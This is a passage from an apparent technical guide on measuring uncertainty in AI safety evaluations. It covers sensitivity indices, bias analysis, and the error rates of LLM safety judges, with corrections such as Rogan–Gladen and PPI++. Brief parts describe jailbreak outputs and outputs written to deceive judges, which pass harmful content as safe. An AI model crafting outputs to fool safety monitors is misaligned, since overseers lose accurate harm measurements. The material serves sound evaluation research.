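The first-order indices add up to 95 per cent, and interactions make up the other 5. The judge's total effect is calculated from pairs of runs that differ only in v. The gaps are 0.195, 0.293, 0.491 and 0.737. Halving and squaring them gives 0.010, 0.021, 0.060 and 0.136, which average 0.057, or 19 per cent of the variance. Total effects add up to more than 100 per cent because each interaction counts once for every input involved.

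The judge's 15 per cent is the average reduction in variance over the values of v that the evaluator might find. Learning that the true v is 0.2 would reduce the variance by 26 per cent, but learning that it is 0.4 would reduce it by only 4 per cent. The *Primer* therefore describes using these indices to choose what to measure as a gamble.

Interactions account for only 5 per cent of the variance here, yet the one-at-a-time calculation was wrong by 0.73. When the interaction share is small, adding up the separate effects works well on average across the whole input range. It can still be badly wrong for a particular combination of inputs, and the combination where every input is high may be the one that matters for safety.

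### Estimating the indices by sampling

Most inputs have a continuous range, so the evaluator has to sample. Puy and colleagues describe the standard procedure for d inputs:

1. Draw two independent tables of input values, A and B, each with N rows and a column for each input.
2. For each input, make a copy of A, called Aᵢ, in which column i comes from B.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the d copies, which takes N(d + 2) runs.
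4. Average over the rows to estimate the two indices:

Sᵢ ≈ mean of f(B) × [f(Aᵢ) − f(A)] / V(y)

Tᵢ ≈ mean of [f(A) − f(Aᵢ)]² / 2V(y)

Matching rows of A and Aᵢ differ only in input i, so the squared difference between their outputs reflects the full effect of that input, including its interactions. Matching rows of B and Aᵢ share only input i, so any correlation between their outputs must come from that input alone.

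These estimates also have errors. In a test with eight inputs and 10,240 runs, Puy and colleagues estimated the largest first-order index at 0.72, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.58 to 0.85, obtained by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the rows). They also estimated the index of a dummy input that has no influence on the output. One real input's estimated total effect, 0.035, was below the dummy's, so they could not distinguish its effect from numerical error. An input's total effect cannot be smaller than its first-order index, but *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that common estimators can produce that result. Such a result suggests that the sample is too small.

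For a pipeline like SWARM's scoring formula, this analysis takes little compute. With five inputs and N = 1,024, it requires 7,168 runs, each a few lines of arithmetic on scores the judge has already given. The judge has to score the transcripts again only if the inputs include the choice of judge or the wording of its prompt. Even then, the transcripts need to be scored only once for each combination of judge and prompt, and each run can look up the scores it needs. Three judges and four prompts, for example, require 12 sets of scores.

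A large simulation of interacting agents, by contrast, may need a lot of computation for each run. A common solution is to fit a faster approximation to a modest number of runs and compute the indices from that. Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, points out that the accuracy of such indices is harder to assess because they contain the approximation's error as well as sampling error.

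### Why a constant bias is invisible

Suppose the evaluator assumes the judge's scores are accurate and uses v = 0.3 in every run. Both of the judge's sensitivity indices are then zero, however biased the judge is, because an input that never varies contributes no variance. If the judge is too lenient by 0.1, the mean net value comes out as 0.21 when it should be −0.01, so the bias changes the sign of the answer even though the judge's indices are zero.

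The bias can also distort how much of the variance is attributed to the other inputs. Harm size accounts for 73 per cent of the remaining variance when v is fixed at 0.2, but only 35 per cent when v is fixed at 0.4, where sharpness accounts for 63 per cent.

The evaluator therefore has to separate the known part of the bias from the unknown part. If a calibration set shows that the judge is too lenient by about 0.1, that 0.1 is a correction and belongs in the report as a shift in the mean, because no sensitivity index will show it. The sensitivity analysis can treat the remaining uncertainty about the bias, perhaps a range of ±0.05, like any other uncertain input.

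Epidemiologists have long treated measurement error this way. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, by Lash, Fox and colleagues, recommends estimating the direction, size and uncertainty of systematic errors, partly to counter researchers' overconfidence in their results. *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error*, which concerns statistics on deaths from abortion, describes probabilistic bias analysis. Researchers decide which biases are likely, use validation studies and expert knowledge to give the size of each a distribution, and then draw from those distributions thousands of times, correcting the result each time. The distributions have to come from outside the study because, as *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains, researchers cannot estimate a measurement's error rates from the data it produced. For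 an AI judge, the outside source is the calibration set.

*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* applies the method to software that looks for strokes in head scans. The researchers compared the software with radiologists' readings, which may be wrong. They assigned distributions to the radiologists' true positive rate, with a mean of 0.92, and true negative rate, with a mean of 0.98. They drew 50,000 pairs of rates and recalculated the software's accuracy for each pair. They discarded draws that implied a negative number of patients and reported the share they kept.

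That share is informative for AI judges too. Suppose the harm judge that flags 11.6 per cent of outputs has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95. Apart from sampling error, a true negative rate below 0.884 would imply a negative harm rate, because the judge would flag more than 11.6 per cent of outputs even if none were harmful. About a third of the draws therefore fail, and the rest give true harm rates between 0 and 7.8 per cent. The flag rate rules out part of the assumed range of true negative rates, but the remaining range of harm rates is still too wide to show whether the system meets a limit of 5 per cent.

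The program must draw the judge's bias once per run and apply it to every item in that run. If it draws a new bias for each item, the bias becomes noise, and over 1,000 items the judge's contribution to the variance of the mean would be about a thousandth of what it should be.

*First-line opioid agonist treatment as prevention against assisting others* shows how to report the shift in an estimate separately from the range of uncertainty around it. The study examined whether people in treatment for opioid addiction were less likely to help others start injecting drugs. Its conventional estimate was a risk ratio of 0.54, with an interval of 0.25 to 1.17 that reflected only random error. Correcting for errors in recording who was in treatment shifted the estimate to 0.48. The interval was 0.26 to 0.86 for systematic error alone and 0.20 to 1.12 for both kinds of error together. The correction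 was therefore modest, and random error contributed more to the total uncertainty than doubt about the bias did.

A pipeline may contain several biases, such as a lenient judge and a curve fitted to unrepresentative interactions. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* warns that analysing biases one at a time can mislead, because it assumes that each acts in isolation. It also notes that correcting for biases one after another can give different answers depending on the order. Sampling all the biases together for each run of the whole pipeline avoids the first problem, and largely avoids the second because the order of the stages is known.

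### Grouping inputs by stage

A realistic pipeline has dozens of uncertain inputs, and the judge alone may have separate error rates for each type of harm. Both indices can also be computed for groups of inputs, as Sobol′ shows. The sampling procedure is almost the same, except that the evaluator swaps all the columns of a group at once. If each stage of the pipeline is a group, five stages need N × 7 runs, however many inputs each contains. Interactions within a stage count towards that stage's first-order index, and interactions between stages appear only in the total effects.

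In the eight-run example, sharpness, harm size and the interaction between them account for 81 per cent of the variance. The judge's total effect is the remaining 19 per cent.

Labelled outcomes can reduce uncertainty about both the judge and the curve, so an evaluator who is considering buying labels should group those two inputs. Together they account for 55 per cent of the variance, more than harm size. Although the judge ranks last on its own, a calibration set large enough to resolve the uncertainty about both would be the best purchase, especially since harm size is partly a value judgement.

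### Coding a choice as an input

A choice between methods can enter the analysis as a random number. Saisana, Münnich and colleagues (2008), in *Applied Sensitivity Analysis of Composite Indicators with R*, did this for an index of countries' knowledge economies. For each run, they drew a number between 0 and 1 to choose the weighting method. Below 0.5, the program weighted all indicators equally, and above 0.5 it derived the weights from a statistical analysis of the data. They used a second number to select one of five ways to put the indicators on a common scale, and a third to decide which indicator, if any, to leave out.

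The welfare function can also be treated as an uncertain input. Suppose the example counts the outsiders who bear the harm as a third party, and welfare is either the sum of the payoffs or the lowest payoff, with equal probability. The sum is the net value already calculated, and the lowest payoff is −h(1 − p). With this input added, there are sixteen runs instead of eight. The choice of rule has a first-order index of 48 per cent, and the judge's index falls from 15 to 5 per cent.

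Part of the 48 per cent arises because a sum that includes gains is always higher than the worst-off party's payoff, even where the two rules would recommend the same decision. An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing an output that means the same thing under both rules, such as which of two systems comes out ahead. The probability of one half serves only to give the rules equal weight. Because the choice of rule is a value judgement, a high index for it is a reason to report the results under each rule separately rather than to collect more data. The *Primer* calls a conclusion "socially robust" if it holds under all the framings that the people concerned bring to it.

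### Correlated inputs

The split into separate parts requires independent inputs, but a judge's error rates are often correlated. A stricter judge catches more harmful outputs but also raises more false alarms, so it has a higher true positive rate and a lower true negative rate.

The indices can be hard to interpret when errors are correlated. Suppose one judge scores two signals that have equal weights in a composite. The errors in the two scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5. Each error then has a first-order index of 75 per cent, because learning one also gives information about the other. Each has a total effect of only 25 per cent, because that is the share of the composite's variance that remains once the other error is known. The first-order indices add up to 150 per cent, and the total effects to 50 per cent.

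Saltelli and colleagues advise modellers to avoid dependent inputs where possible by writing the dependence into the model. For the strict judge, the evaluator could make the judge's threshold an input, calculate both error rates from it, and add an independent noise term. The inputs would then be independent, and one of them would be a threshold that the evaluator can adjust.

Where that isn't practical, Shapley effects give shares that add up to 100 per cent. They adapt the economist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The evaluator imagines learning the inputs one after another and records how much more of the variance each one explains. The Shapley effect of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders. In the example with two signals, whichever error comes first explains 75 per cent and the other explains 25, so each has a Shapley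 effect of 50 per cent. With independent inputs, the method splits every interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the eight-run example, the shares are 17 per cent for the judge, 39 for sharpness and 44 for harm size.

Shapley effects are less useful for deciding what to measure or fix, because an input that the formula never uses can receive a positive share just by being correlated with one it does use. The number of possible orders of the inputs also grows quickly, from 120 for five inputs to more than 3.6 million for ten, although programs can use a sample of them.

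### What the ranking depends on

The same eight runs rank the inputs differently for different outputs:

| Output | Judge | Sharpness | Harm size | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, and so toxicity | 28% | 67% | 0% | 5% |
| Net value | 15% | 37% | 43% | 5% |
| Whether net value is negative | 7% | 7% | 60% | 27% |

Harm size does not affect p, so the judge and the curve account for all of its variance. Their shares of the variance are the same for toxicity as long as the set of accepted interactions stays the same. In the last row, the output is 1 if the interaction does more harm than good and 0 otherwise. The judge's first-order index is then only 7 per cent, but its total effect is 27 per cent, because its bias determines the output when the curve is steep and the harm is large. A statement that the judge contributes 15 per cent of the uncertainty therefore means little unless it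 names the output.

Puy and colleagues caution that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the output is very skewed, as the losses from rare disasters are. An evaluator who cares mainly about the worst outcomes can instead separate the runs that cross a danger threshold from the rest and check which inputs differ between the two groups, a method the *Primer* calls Monte Carlo filtering. In the example, all three runs with a negative net value have h = 3, and two of the three have v = 0.2.

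The ranking depends just as much on the ranges of the inputs. If harm size ran from 1.5 to 2.5 instead of 1 to 3, its share of the variance of net value would fall from 43 to 16 per cent, and the judge's share would rise from 15 to 23 per cent. If the true v were 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.2 or 0.4, the judge would move from last place to first, with 40 per cent of the variance.

Since most of these ranges are guesses, a critic could fairly say that the percentages only restate the guesses in a more impressive form. Modellers can also manipulate the ranges. Saltelli and colleagues' 2017 review reports a concern that modellers "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks acceptable. A developer that wanted its judge to seem unimportant could widen the range for harm size to 0–4, which would cut the judge's share from 15 to 7 per cent without changing the judge.

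Leaving an input fixed is also a guess, because it assumes a range of zero width, and readers are less likely to notice it. An evaluator who publishes the ranges lets others challenge them and rerun the analysis. Publishing the variance each input contributes, as well as its share of the total, makes manipulation easier to detect. For example, widening the range for harm size from 1–3 to 0–4 halves the judge's share, but the variance due to the judge alone stays at 0.046.

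The evaluator can then vary the ranges and report where the ranking changes. In the example, the judge's bias replaces harm size as the largest source of variance once the range for v widens from 0.2–0.4 to about 0.13–0.47. The judge's bias therefore ranks first only for readers who think it could exceed about 0.17 in either direction. Calibration labels can help settle disagreements about how large the bias could be. If there is no good basis for choosing a distribution, the evaluator can show the result for each value on a grid. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* describes this approach alongside probabilistic bias analysis.

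Publishing the ranges and varying them cannot help if the truth lies outside all of them. Saltelli and colleagues call this a framing error, which sensitivity analysis cannot correct. They also quote the econometrician Edward Leamer, who said the set of assumptions should be "wide enough to be credible" and the resulting range of conclusions "narrow enough to be useful". In the eight-run example, the net value ranges from −0.70 to 1.07, so on these assumptions the evaluator cannot yet say whether the interaction does more good than harm.

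## Judges tested against human labels

Most of the worked examples so far assumed that the judge had true positive and true negative rates of 0.9. Comparisons with human labels show that real rates can be much lower and that they vary with the material being judged. This variation causes more trouble than the low average. An evaluator can correct for known error rates, but error rates that differ between two systems create a false gap between their scores.

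### Errors that depend on the material

*A Coin Flip for Safety* audited safety judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found them close to chance. The labels were for responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce harmful content. Earlier checks of judges did not cover the changes that jailbreaks introduce. The attacked models write in different styles, the attacks distort their output, and some scenarios are more ambiguous than others. The judges often fail because these factors interact unpredictably.

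When J is near zero, scores barely reflect real differences between systems. An attack can then score well by producing text that the judge mistakes for harm, and the audit found that this accounts for part of the reported success of many attacks. It proposes a benchmark, ReliableBench, limited to behaviours that are easier to judge consistently. That should make scores more accurate, but it leaves out harms that are hard to recognise.

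In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as to the style of a model's output, raised the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. An increase of that size lowers the measured harm rate by about half a percentage point if 2 per cent of outputs are harmful, but by 12 points if half are, as may happen in a test of attacks. Judges missed even more when outputs were written to deceive them, and some passed every harmful output as safe.

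In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) measured how particular phrases affected 11 judges from five model families, all released by 2024. They used 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts, with three human annotators per pair. In one test, the judge compared a response with a copy that differed only by an opening apology. The right answer was always a tie, but most judges preferred the copy with the apology. The net preference reached 98 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo, whereas Command R Plus showed almost none and Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

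The 98 per cent figure exaggerates the practical problem, because the apology was the only difference between the two texts. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to every response from one of two different models. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 points, still enough to reverse many comparisons. The order of the two responses changed it by up to 29 points, but an evaluator can remove most of that effect by judging each pair in both orders. There is no such remedy for the apology, because it is part of how one of the models writes. Judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily more robust, and panels of judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

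### When errors cancel and when they do not

An example from outside safety shows how large the effect on a comparison can be. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. The judges did not see the final answers, but Fiedler knew whether each one was correct.

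| Subject | | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| | According to the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Law | True accuracy | 33.4% | 30.8% | +2.6 |
| | According to the judge | 72.3% | 69.8% | +2.5 |

The judge in the table is Mistral Large. In law, it overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points but got the difference between them almost exactly right. In biology, its errors were much smaller, but they went in opposite directions and put the wrong model ahead. On the questions Fiedler set aside to measure error rates, the judge accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct biology answers and only 75 per cent of Gemma's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Qwen ahead by 11.5 points, although it comes from the same family as Gemma 3.

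The judge measured the difference in law accurately partly by luck. Its J there was below 0.2 for both models, which should have shrunk the 2.6-point gap to about half a point, but a small difference between the two models' error rates happened to make up the rest. An evaluator who sees only the judge's scores cannot tell the law case from the biology case.

### Changing the definition of harm

Evaluators often write their own safety policy into the judge's prompt and assume the judge applies it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety. One altered policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, so that even a request for resources on self-harm broke the rules. On 779 prompts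 in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed over 15 per cent of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5 per cent. Their accuracy under the stated policy fell by up to 0.15.

Removing the definition from the prompt changed accuracy by at most about 0.02 under the standard policy. High agreement with human labels therefore doesn't show that a judge used the definition, because most published definitions resemble what the models learned in training. The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with that training, and most correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but renamed the two labels "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, but still too few.

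Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges records of AI agents at work and replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. Between 32 and 71 per cent of verdicts changed, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. This result can be reconciled with the earlier one if judges have learned what "strict" and "lenient" mean but tend not to follow a new list of harmful topics. The study's measure also covers only the direction of the changes, so a judge could score perfectly while changing far more verdicts than people would under the same two policies.

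The judges' verdicts also changed with wording that should have made no difference. Three annotators confirmed that a set of rewritten policies had the same meaning as the original, and Weng and colleagues subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when they reran the same prompt. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed a further 9.1 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. The paper reports this as the maximum, but its results include 10.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash when only the sentence structure changed. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger and more recent judge, showed no effect beyond the rerun noise, so this weakness may be fading in the strongest models.

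A judge that does not apply the evaluator's policy is biased relative to that policy, even if its labels are perfectly consistent. A composite score built on those labels reflects the judge's criteria for harm, regardless of the definition in the documentation.

### Injecting errors into a judge's labels

An evaluator using an imperfect judge can check whether the conclusions would hold if the judge made more errors. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) did this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, a study of collaboration between people and chatbots. Language-model judges read 638 conversations, split the work into goals and requirements, and labelled who had shaped each one. A manual check found errors in 3 to 8 per cent of the labels, depending on the step.

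The researchers then deliberately corrupted the labels at rates from 0 to 30 per cent. Each label independently had that chance of receiving an error, drawn at random from seven kinds found in the manual check, such as crediting the wrong speaker or dropping a requirement. They ran 300 trials at each rate and recalculated the study's four main findings in each trial.

| Finding | Survived at 10% error | Survived at 30% error |
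|---|---|---|
| Users do most of the goal-shaping, models most of the execution | 100% | 100% |
| Models shape specific goals more than general ones | 100% | 100% |
| Models shape goals more in technical tasks | 100% | 100% |
| The assistant's indirect influence on users grows during a conversation | 98% | 86% |

A 30 per cent error rate lowered the models' share of the execution by only 5 percentage points. Users did 75 to 89 per cent of the goal-shaping, so an error of that size couldn't reverse the first finding. The trend over time was less robust and did not hold in one trial in seven at the highest error rate.

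Any evaluator with stored labels could copy the method with little effort, but random, independent errors are the least dangerous kind. Suppose two models have true harm rates of 10 and 12 per cent, with 1,000 outputs each. If a random 5 per cent of all labels are wrong, or 100 labels, the expected measured rates are 14 and 15.8 per cent, so the gap shrinks slightly and their order stays the same. If the same 100 errors are all false alarms on the first model, its measured rate rises to 20 per cent and it appears much worse than the second.

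A more demanding version of the test would inject errors into only one system's labels, or only into outputs with a particular feature such as an apology, and find the error rate at which the conclusion reverses. For these two models, with an otherwise perfect judge, the conclusion reverses when the false alarm rate is just over 2 percentage points higher on the first model. The biases researchers have measured in real judges are often larger.

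### The Rogan–Gladen correction

With a calibration set, an evaluator can remove the average effect of the judge's errors. The oldest method starts from the formula given earlier, in which the observed rate is J times the true rate plus the false alarm rate. Solving it for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

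true rate = (observed rate + true negative rate − 1) / J

When both of the judge's rates are 0.9 and its measured result is 11.6 per cent, this formula gives (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.02, which is correct.

In practice all three inputs are estimates. Write F for the share of outputs that the judge flags, t for the true rate, and q₁ and q₀ for the true positive and true negative rates. Differentiating the formula shows how an error in each input affects the result. A small error in F is multiplied by 1/J, an error in q₀ by (1 − t)/J, and an error in q₁ by −t/J. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the sampling variance of its input, and adding them up gives the variance that Lee and colleagues use for their confidence interval:

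variance ≈ [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − t)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the calibration set. The variance is only roughly proportional to 1/J², because the bracketed terms also depend on the judge's error rates.

A judge with a true positive rate of 0.96 and a true negative rate of 0.25 catches nearly all harmful outputs but also flags three quarters of the harmless ones. Its J is 0.21, so dividing by J² multiplies the variance by about 23 and the width of the confidence interval by nearly 5. Scoring more outputs with the judge reduces only the first term in the brackets, and reducing the other two requires more human labels.

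The formula also shows where those labels are most useful. With a harm rate of 2 per cent, uncertainty about the true negative rate is weighted by 0.98² and uncertainty about the true positive rate by 0.02². If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of output, the best calibration set has 49 harmless outputs for every harmful one, as a random sample would. A set of mostly striking harmful examples is good for studying misses but poor for correcting a harm rate.

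An evaluator could estimate the harm rate from the human labels alone, so Lee and colleagues ask when the corrected judge is more precise. They derive the answer for a large calibration set, unlimited judge scores and equal true positive and true negative rates. If both rates are 0.9, the corrected judge is more precise when the true harm rate is between 17 and 83 per cent. At a harm rate of 2 per cent, both rates must be above about 98 per cent. If J is below 0.71, the human labels alone are more precise at every harm rate. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition for the corrected judge to be more precise, although a judge did on an easier benchmark.

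### Prediction-powered estimators

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average error without estimating its false-positive and false-negative rates. The evaluator subtracts the human average from the judge's average on the labelled outputs, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the unlabelled outputs. If people call 20 per cent of the labelled outputs harmful, and the judge flags 28 per cent of those outputs and 26 per cent of the unlabelled ones, the estimate is 26 − (28 − 20) = 18 per cent.

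A tuned version, usually called PPI++, uses the judge only as much as its accuracy justifies:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method. The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance, and for a useless judge the best value is zero, which leaves only the average of the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen method instead divides by J, so its result becomes less stable as the judge gets worse.

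The table shows the half-widths of 95 per cent confidence intervals, in percentage points, calculated with the published variance formulas. The calculations assume a true harm rate of 20 per cent, 200 randomly chosen human labels, and another 1,000 outputs that only the judge has scored.

| Method | Both rates 0.9 (J = 0.8) | Rates 0.96 and 0.25 (J = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.5 | 5.5 |
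| Rogan–Gladen | 6.2 | 29 |
| PPI++ | 4.1 | 5.4 |

With PPI++, the better judge narrows the interval by about a quarter, while the worse judge barely narrows it. With Rogan–Gladen, the worse judge makes the result so uncertain that the evaluator would have done better to ignore that judge.

Chen and colleagues prove that even the basic prediction-powered method has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method beats the tuned version for yes-or-no labels in large samples. They also compared the methods on votes in which people chose between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. With human labels for a tenth of the votes (41 to 49 labels), the 90 per cent intervals for a win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method. Those labels alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so even the best method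 gained nothing from these judges.

Rogan–Gladen still works when the calibration set contains a different share of harmful outputs from the test set, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same, whereas prediction-powered methods need labels that represent the outputs under test. Suppose an evaluator builds a calibration set that is half harmful, then tests a model with a harm rate of 2 per cent. A judge that correctly labels 90 per cent of harmful outputs and 90 per cent of harmless ones flags half of the calibration set, so its false positives and false negatives cancel out. The basic prediction-powered method therefore makes no correction and gives a harm rate of 11.6 per cent, while Rogan–Gladen gives 2 per cent. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

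### Reusing a calibration set for another model

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators have reason to reuse them. They can test a new judge on outputs that people have already labelled. Reusing the labels to estimate a judge's error rates on a new model is harder, because the labels describe another model's outputs. They are useful only if the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate on both models.

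Fiedler derives the bias if it does not. In large samples, when an evaluator uses error rates measured on an old model to correct the score of a new one, the estimate is off by:

[t × (change in true positive rate) − (1 − t) × (change in true negative rate)] / J

where t is the new model's true rate, J comes from the old model, and each change is the new model's value minus the old one's. Suppose the judge had both rates at 0.9 on the old model, but its true negative rate on the new model is 0.88. If the new model's true harm rate is 2 per cent, the corrected estimate is about 4.5 per cent. A difference of 2 percentage points in one error rate has more than doubled the answer.

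In the biology comparison, the uncorrected judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, when Gemma was really 4.8 points ahead. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen. This shared correction widened the deficit to 33 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49, so a standard statistical method gave the wrong direction with an interval that excluded zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction but drew them from both models. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 15 points, and its interval just missed the true value.

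Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, as it did in biology, the evaluator shouldn't share a calibration set between the models. Sharing may be unsafe even when the interval includes zero. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to 0.02 and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

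The check also requires much of the labelling that reuse was meant to avoid. An evaluator needs roughly 1,700 labelled harmless outputs from each model to estimate the difference between two true negative rates of about 0.9 to within 2 percentage points. An evaluator with that many labels from the new model has little need for the old calibration set. Reuse makes more sense across a series of similar tests, such as successive versions of one model under the same attack, where an evaluator has already shown that the error rates are stable. It is hard to justify across different models and attacks, because both affected the judges unpredictably in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

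### Better probabilities and worse decisions

Some judges report a probability instead of a label, and evaluators often adjust these probabilities with a curve fitted to labelled examples. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a curve fitted on one kind of task works on another. Thirteen judges estimated the probability that answers were correct in eight areas, including mathematics, summarisation and computer code. The study compared these estimates with automatic labels, not human ones. Fixed rules, such as matching the reference answer or running the code, determined which answers were correct, and a small language model decided some borderline cases.

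The main experiment tested Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter logistic curve, on eight fairly small judges. When the researchers applied a curve fitted in one area to a new one, the judges' probabilities improved on average but got worse in 34 per cent of cases. A one-parameter curve fitted to just 16 labelled answers from the new area made them worse in only 9 per cent. For four larger judges, whose original probabilities were better, the transferred Platt curve did more harm than good.

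Afrin and Shihab also examined decisions based on the probabilities. Their rule accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, which incurred a loss of 0.5. A Platt curve fitted to all the other areas together raised the average loss from 0.507 to 0.728. It moved many scores below the threshold, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74 to 37 per cent.

A judge's probabilities can become more accurate while the decisions based on them get worse. Suppose a judge gives every answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, but only 55 per cent are correct. A calibration curve fitted on other data lowers the 0.9 to 0.4, which is closer to the true rate. Suppose also that accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.5, so the rule accepts an answer only if its probability is above 0.5. Before the adjustment, the rule accepts every answer,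 and the average loss is 0.45. After it, the rule abstains every time and the loss rises to 0.5, because the adjusted probability is below the threshold while the true rate is above it.

The direction of Afrin and Shihab's result is more trustworthy than its size. If a wrong acceptance carried a penalty of 1, a rule that accepted 37 per cent of answers would have a penalty of at most 0.685, even if every accepted answer were wrong. The reported 0.728 must therefore assume a higher penalty or contain an error. The researchers also used a different curve in the decision test from the ones behind the average improvement, which they fitted to one area at a time. An evaluator who refits the curve for a pipeline that accepts or rejects interactions by their probability therefore needs to check the decisions again as well as the fit.

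### When people disagree about harm

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that either people do not disagree or a rule agreed in advance settles their disagreements. Alloula and colleagues reject the idea of a single correct answer in safety, and note that a request about alcohol may be acceptable in one country and unsafe in another.

The rule for settling disagreements between human labellers can change the harm rate more than the judge does. Suppose three people label each of 100 outputs. All three label 10 outputs harmful, only one labels another 30 harmful, and nobody labels the other 60 harmful. The harm rate is 10 per cent by majority vote, 20 per cent if each output counts in proportion to its harmful labels, and 40 per cent if one harmful label is enough. A calibration set can correct the judge towards any of these figures,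 but it can't show which one the evaluator should use. The judge's error rates also depend on the rule, because flagging one of the 30 disputed outputs is a false alarm under majority vote but a correct detection if one harmful label is enough.

ASSEBench, one of the datasets that Weng and colleagues used, has both a strict and a lenient human label for each of its 1,476 safety records. The two labels differ for about 10 per cent of records. Even with a perfect judge, the harm rate could therefore differ by up to about 10 percentage points depending on which labels the evaluator adopts. Labelling more records under both standards would measure that difference more precisely but would not remove it.

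More labels help with annotators' careless mistakes, and they can show how many people object to an output and who they are, and how closely a judge follows a stated policy. The choice between policies is a value judgement, like the choice of welfare function, so the evaluator can correct the judge and report a harm rate separately for each policy. Averaging the strict and lenient labels would give a harm rate for a policy that nobody had proposed.

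## Studies that vary judges, prompts and test items together

Researchers can vary the judge, the wording of its prompt and the test items, and measure how much the scores change. This is cheaper than comparing a judge with human labels, and it shows how much a result depends on these choices, but not whether any of the scores is correct.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every judge scores every item with every version of the prompt, usually several times. If one judge gives higher scores than the others across all items and prompts, the difference is a judge effect. If its scores are higher only on certain items, such as medical questions, the difference is an item-by-judge interaction. Differences between repeated scores from the same judge, prompt and item are noise.

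Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the variance due to each factor and each interaction, a step called a G-study. A second step, the D-study, uses those variances to predict the error of designs that nobody has run. For an average over N items, M judges and V prompts, the main terms are:

variance of the average ≈ σ²(item)/N + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item × judge)/(N·M) + σ²(prompt × judge)/(V·M)

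Three of these five terms do not contain N, so adding items leaves them unchanged.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the method on simulated scores for 120 short texts by learners of English. Scores from a single judge with a single prompt were highly consistent between runs, with an agreement of 0.93, but their reliability was only 0.74 once other judges and prompts counted as possible sources of error. Running the same judge five times raised the reliability to 0.78, while four calls spread over two judges and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

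The evaluator also has to decide whether to treat the judges as a sample of all competent judges or as the measuring instrument itself. With three judges and four prompts, Kishore's reliability is 0.93 if the claim covers all competent judges and 0.98 if it covers only these three. The wider claim is hard to support with so few judges because the variance between their average scores is poorly estimated, at 0.08 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

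The calculation resembles the variance-based sensitivity analysis described earlier, whose eight-run example was a small crossed design. The main difference is that in a sensitivity analysis the evaluator supplies a range for each input, whereas a crossed study measures how much real judges and prompts differ. But a crossed study usually stops at the judge's score and leaves out the curve, the payoffs and the welfare function. An evaluator can combine the two by using the measured variance between judges to set the judge's range in a sensitivity analysis of the whole pipeline. That range will still be too narrow if all the judges share a bias.

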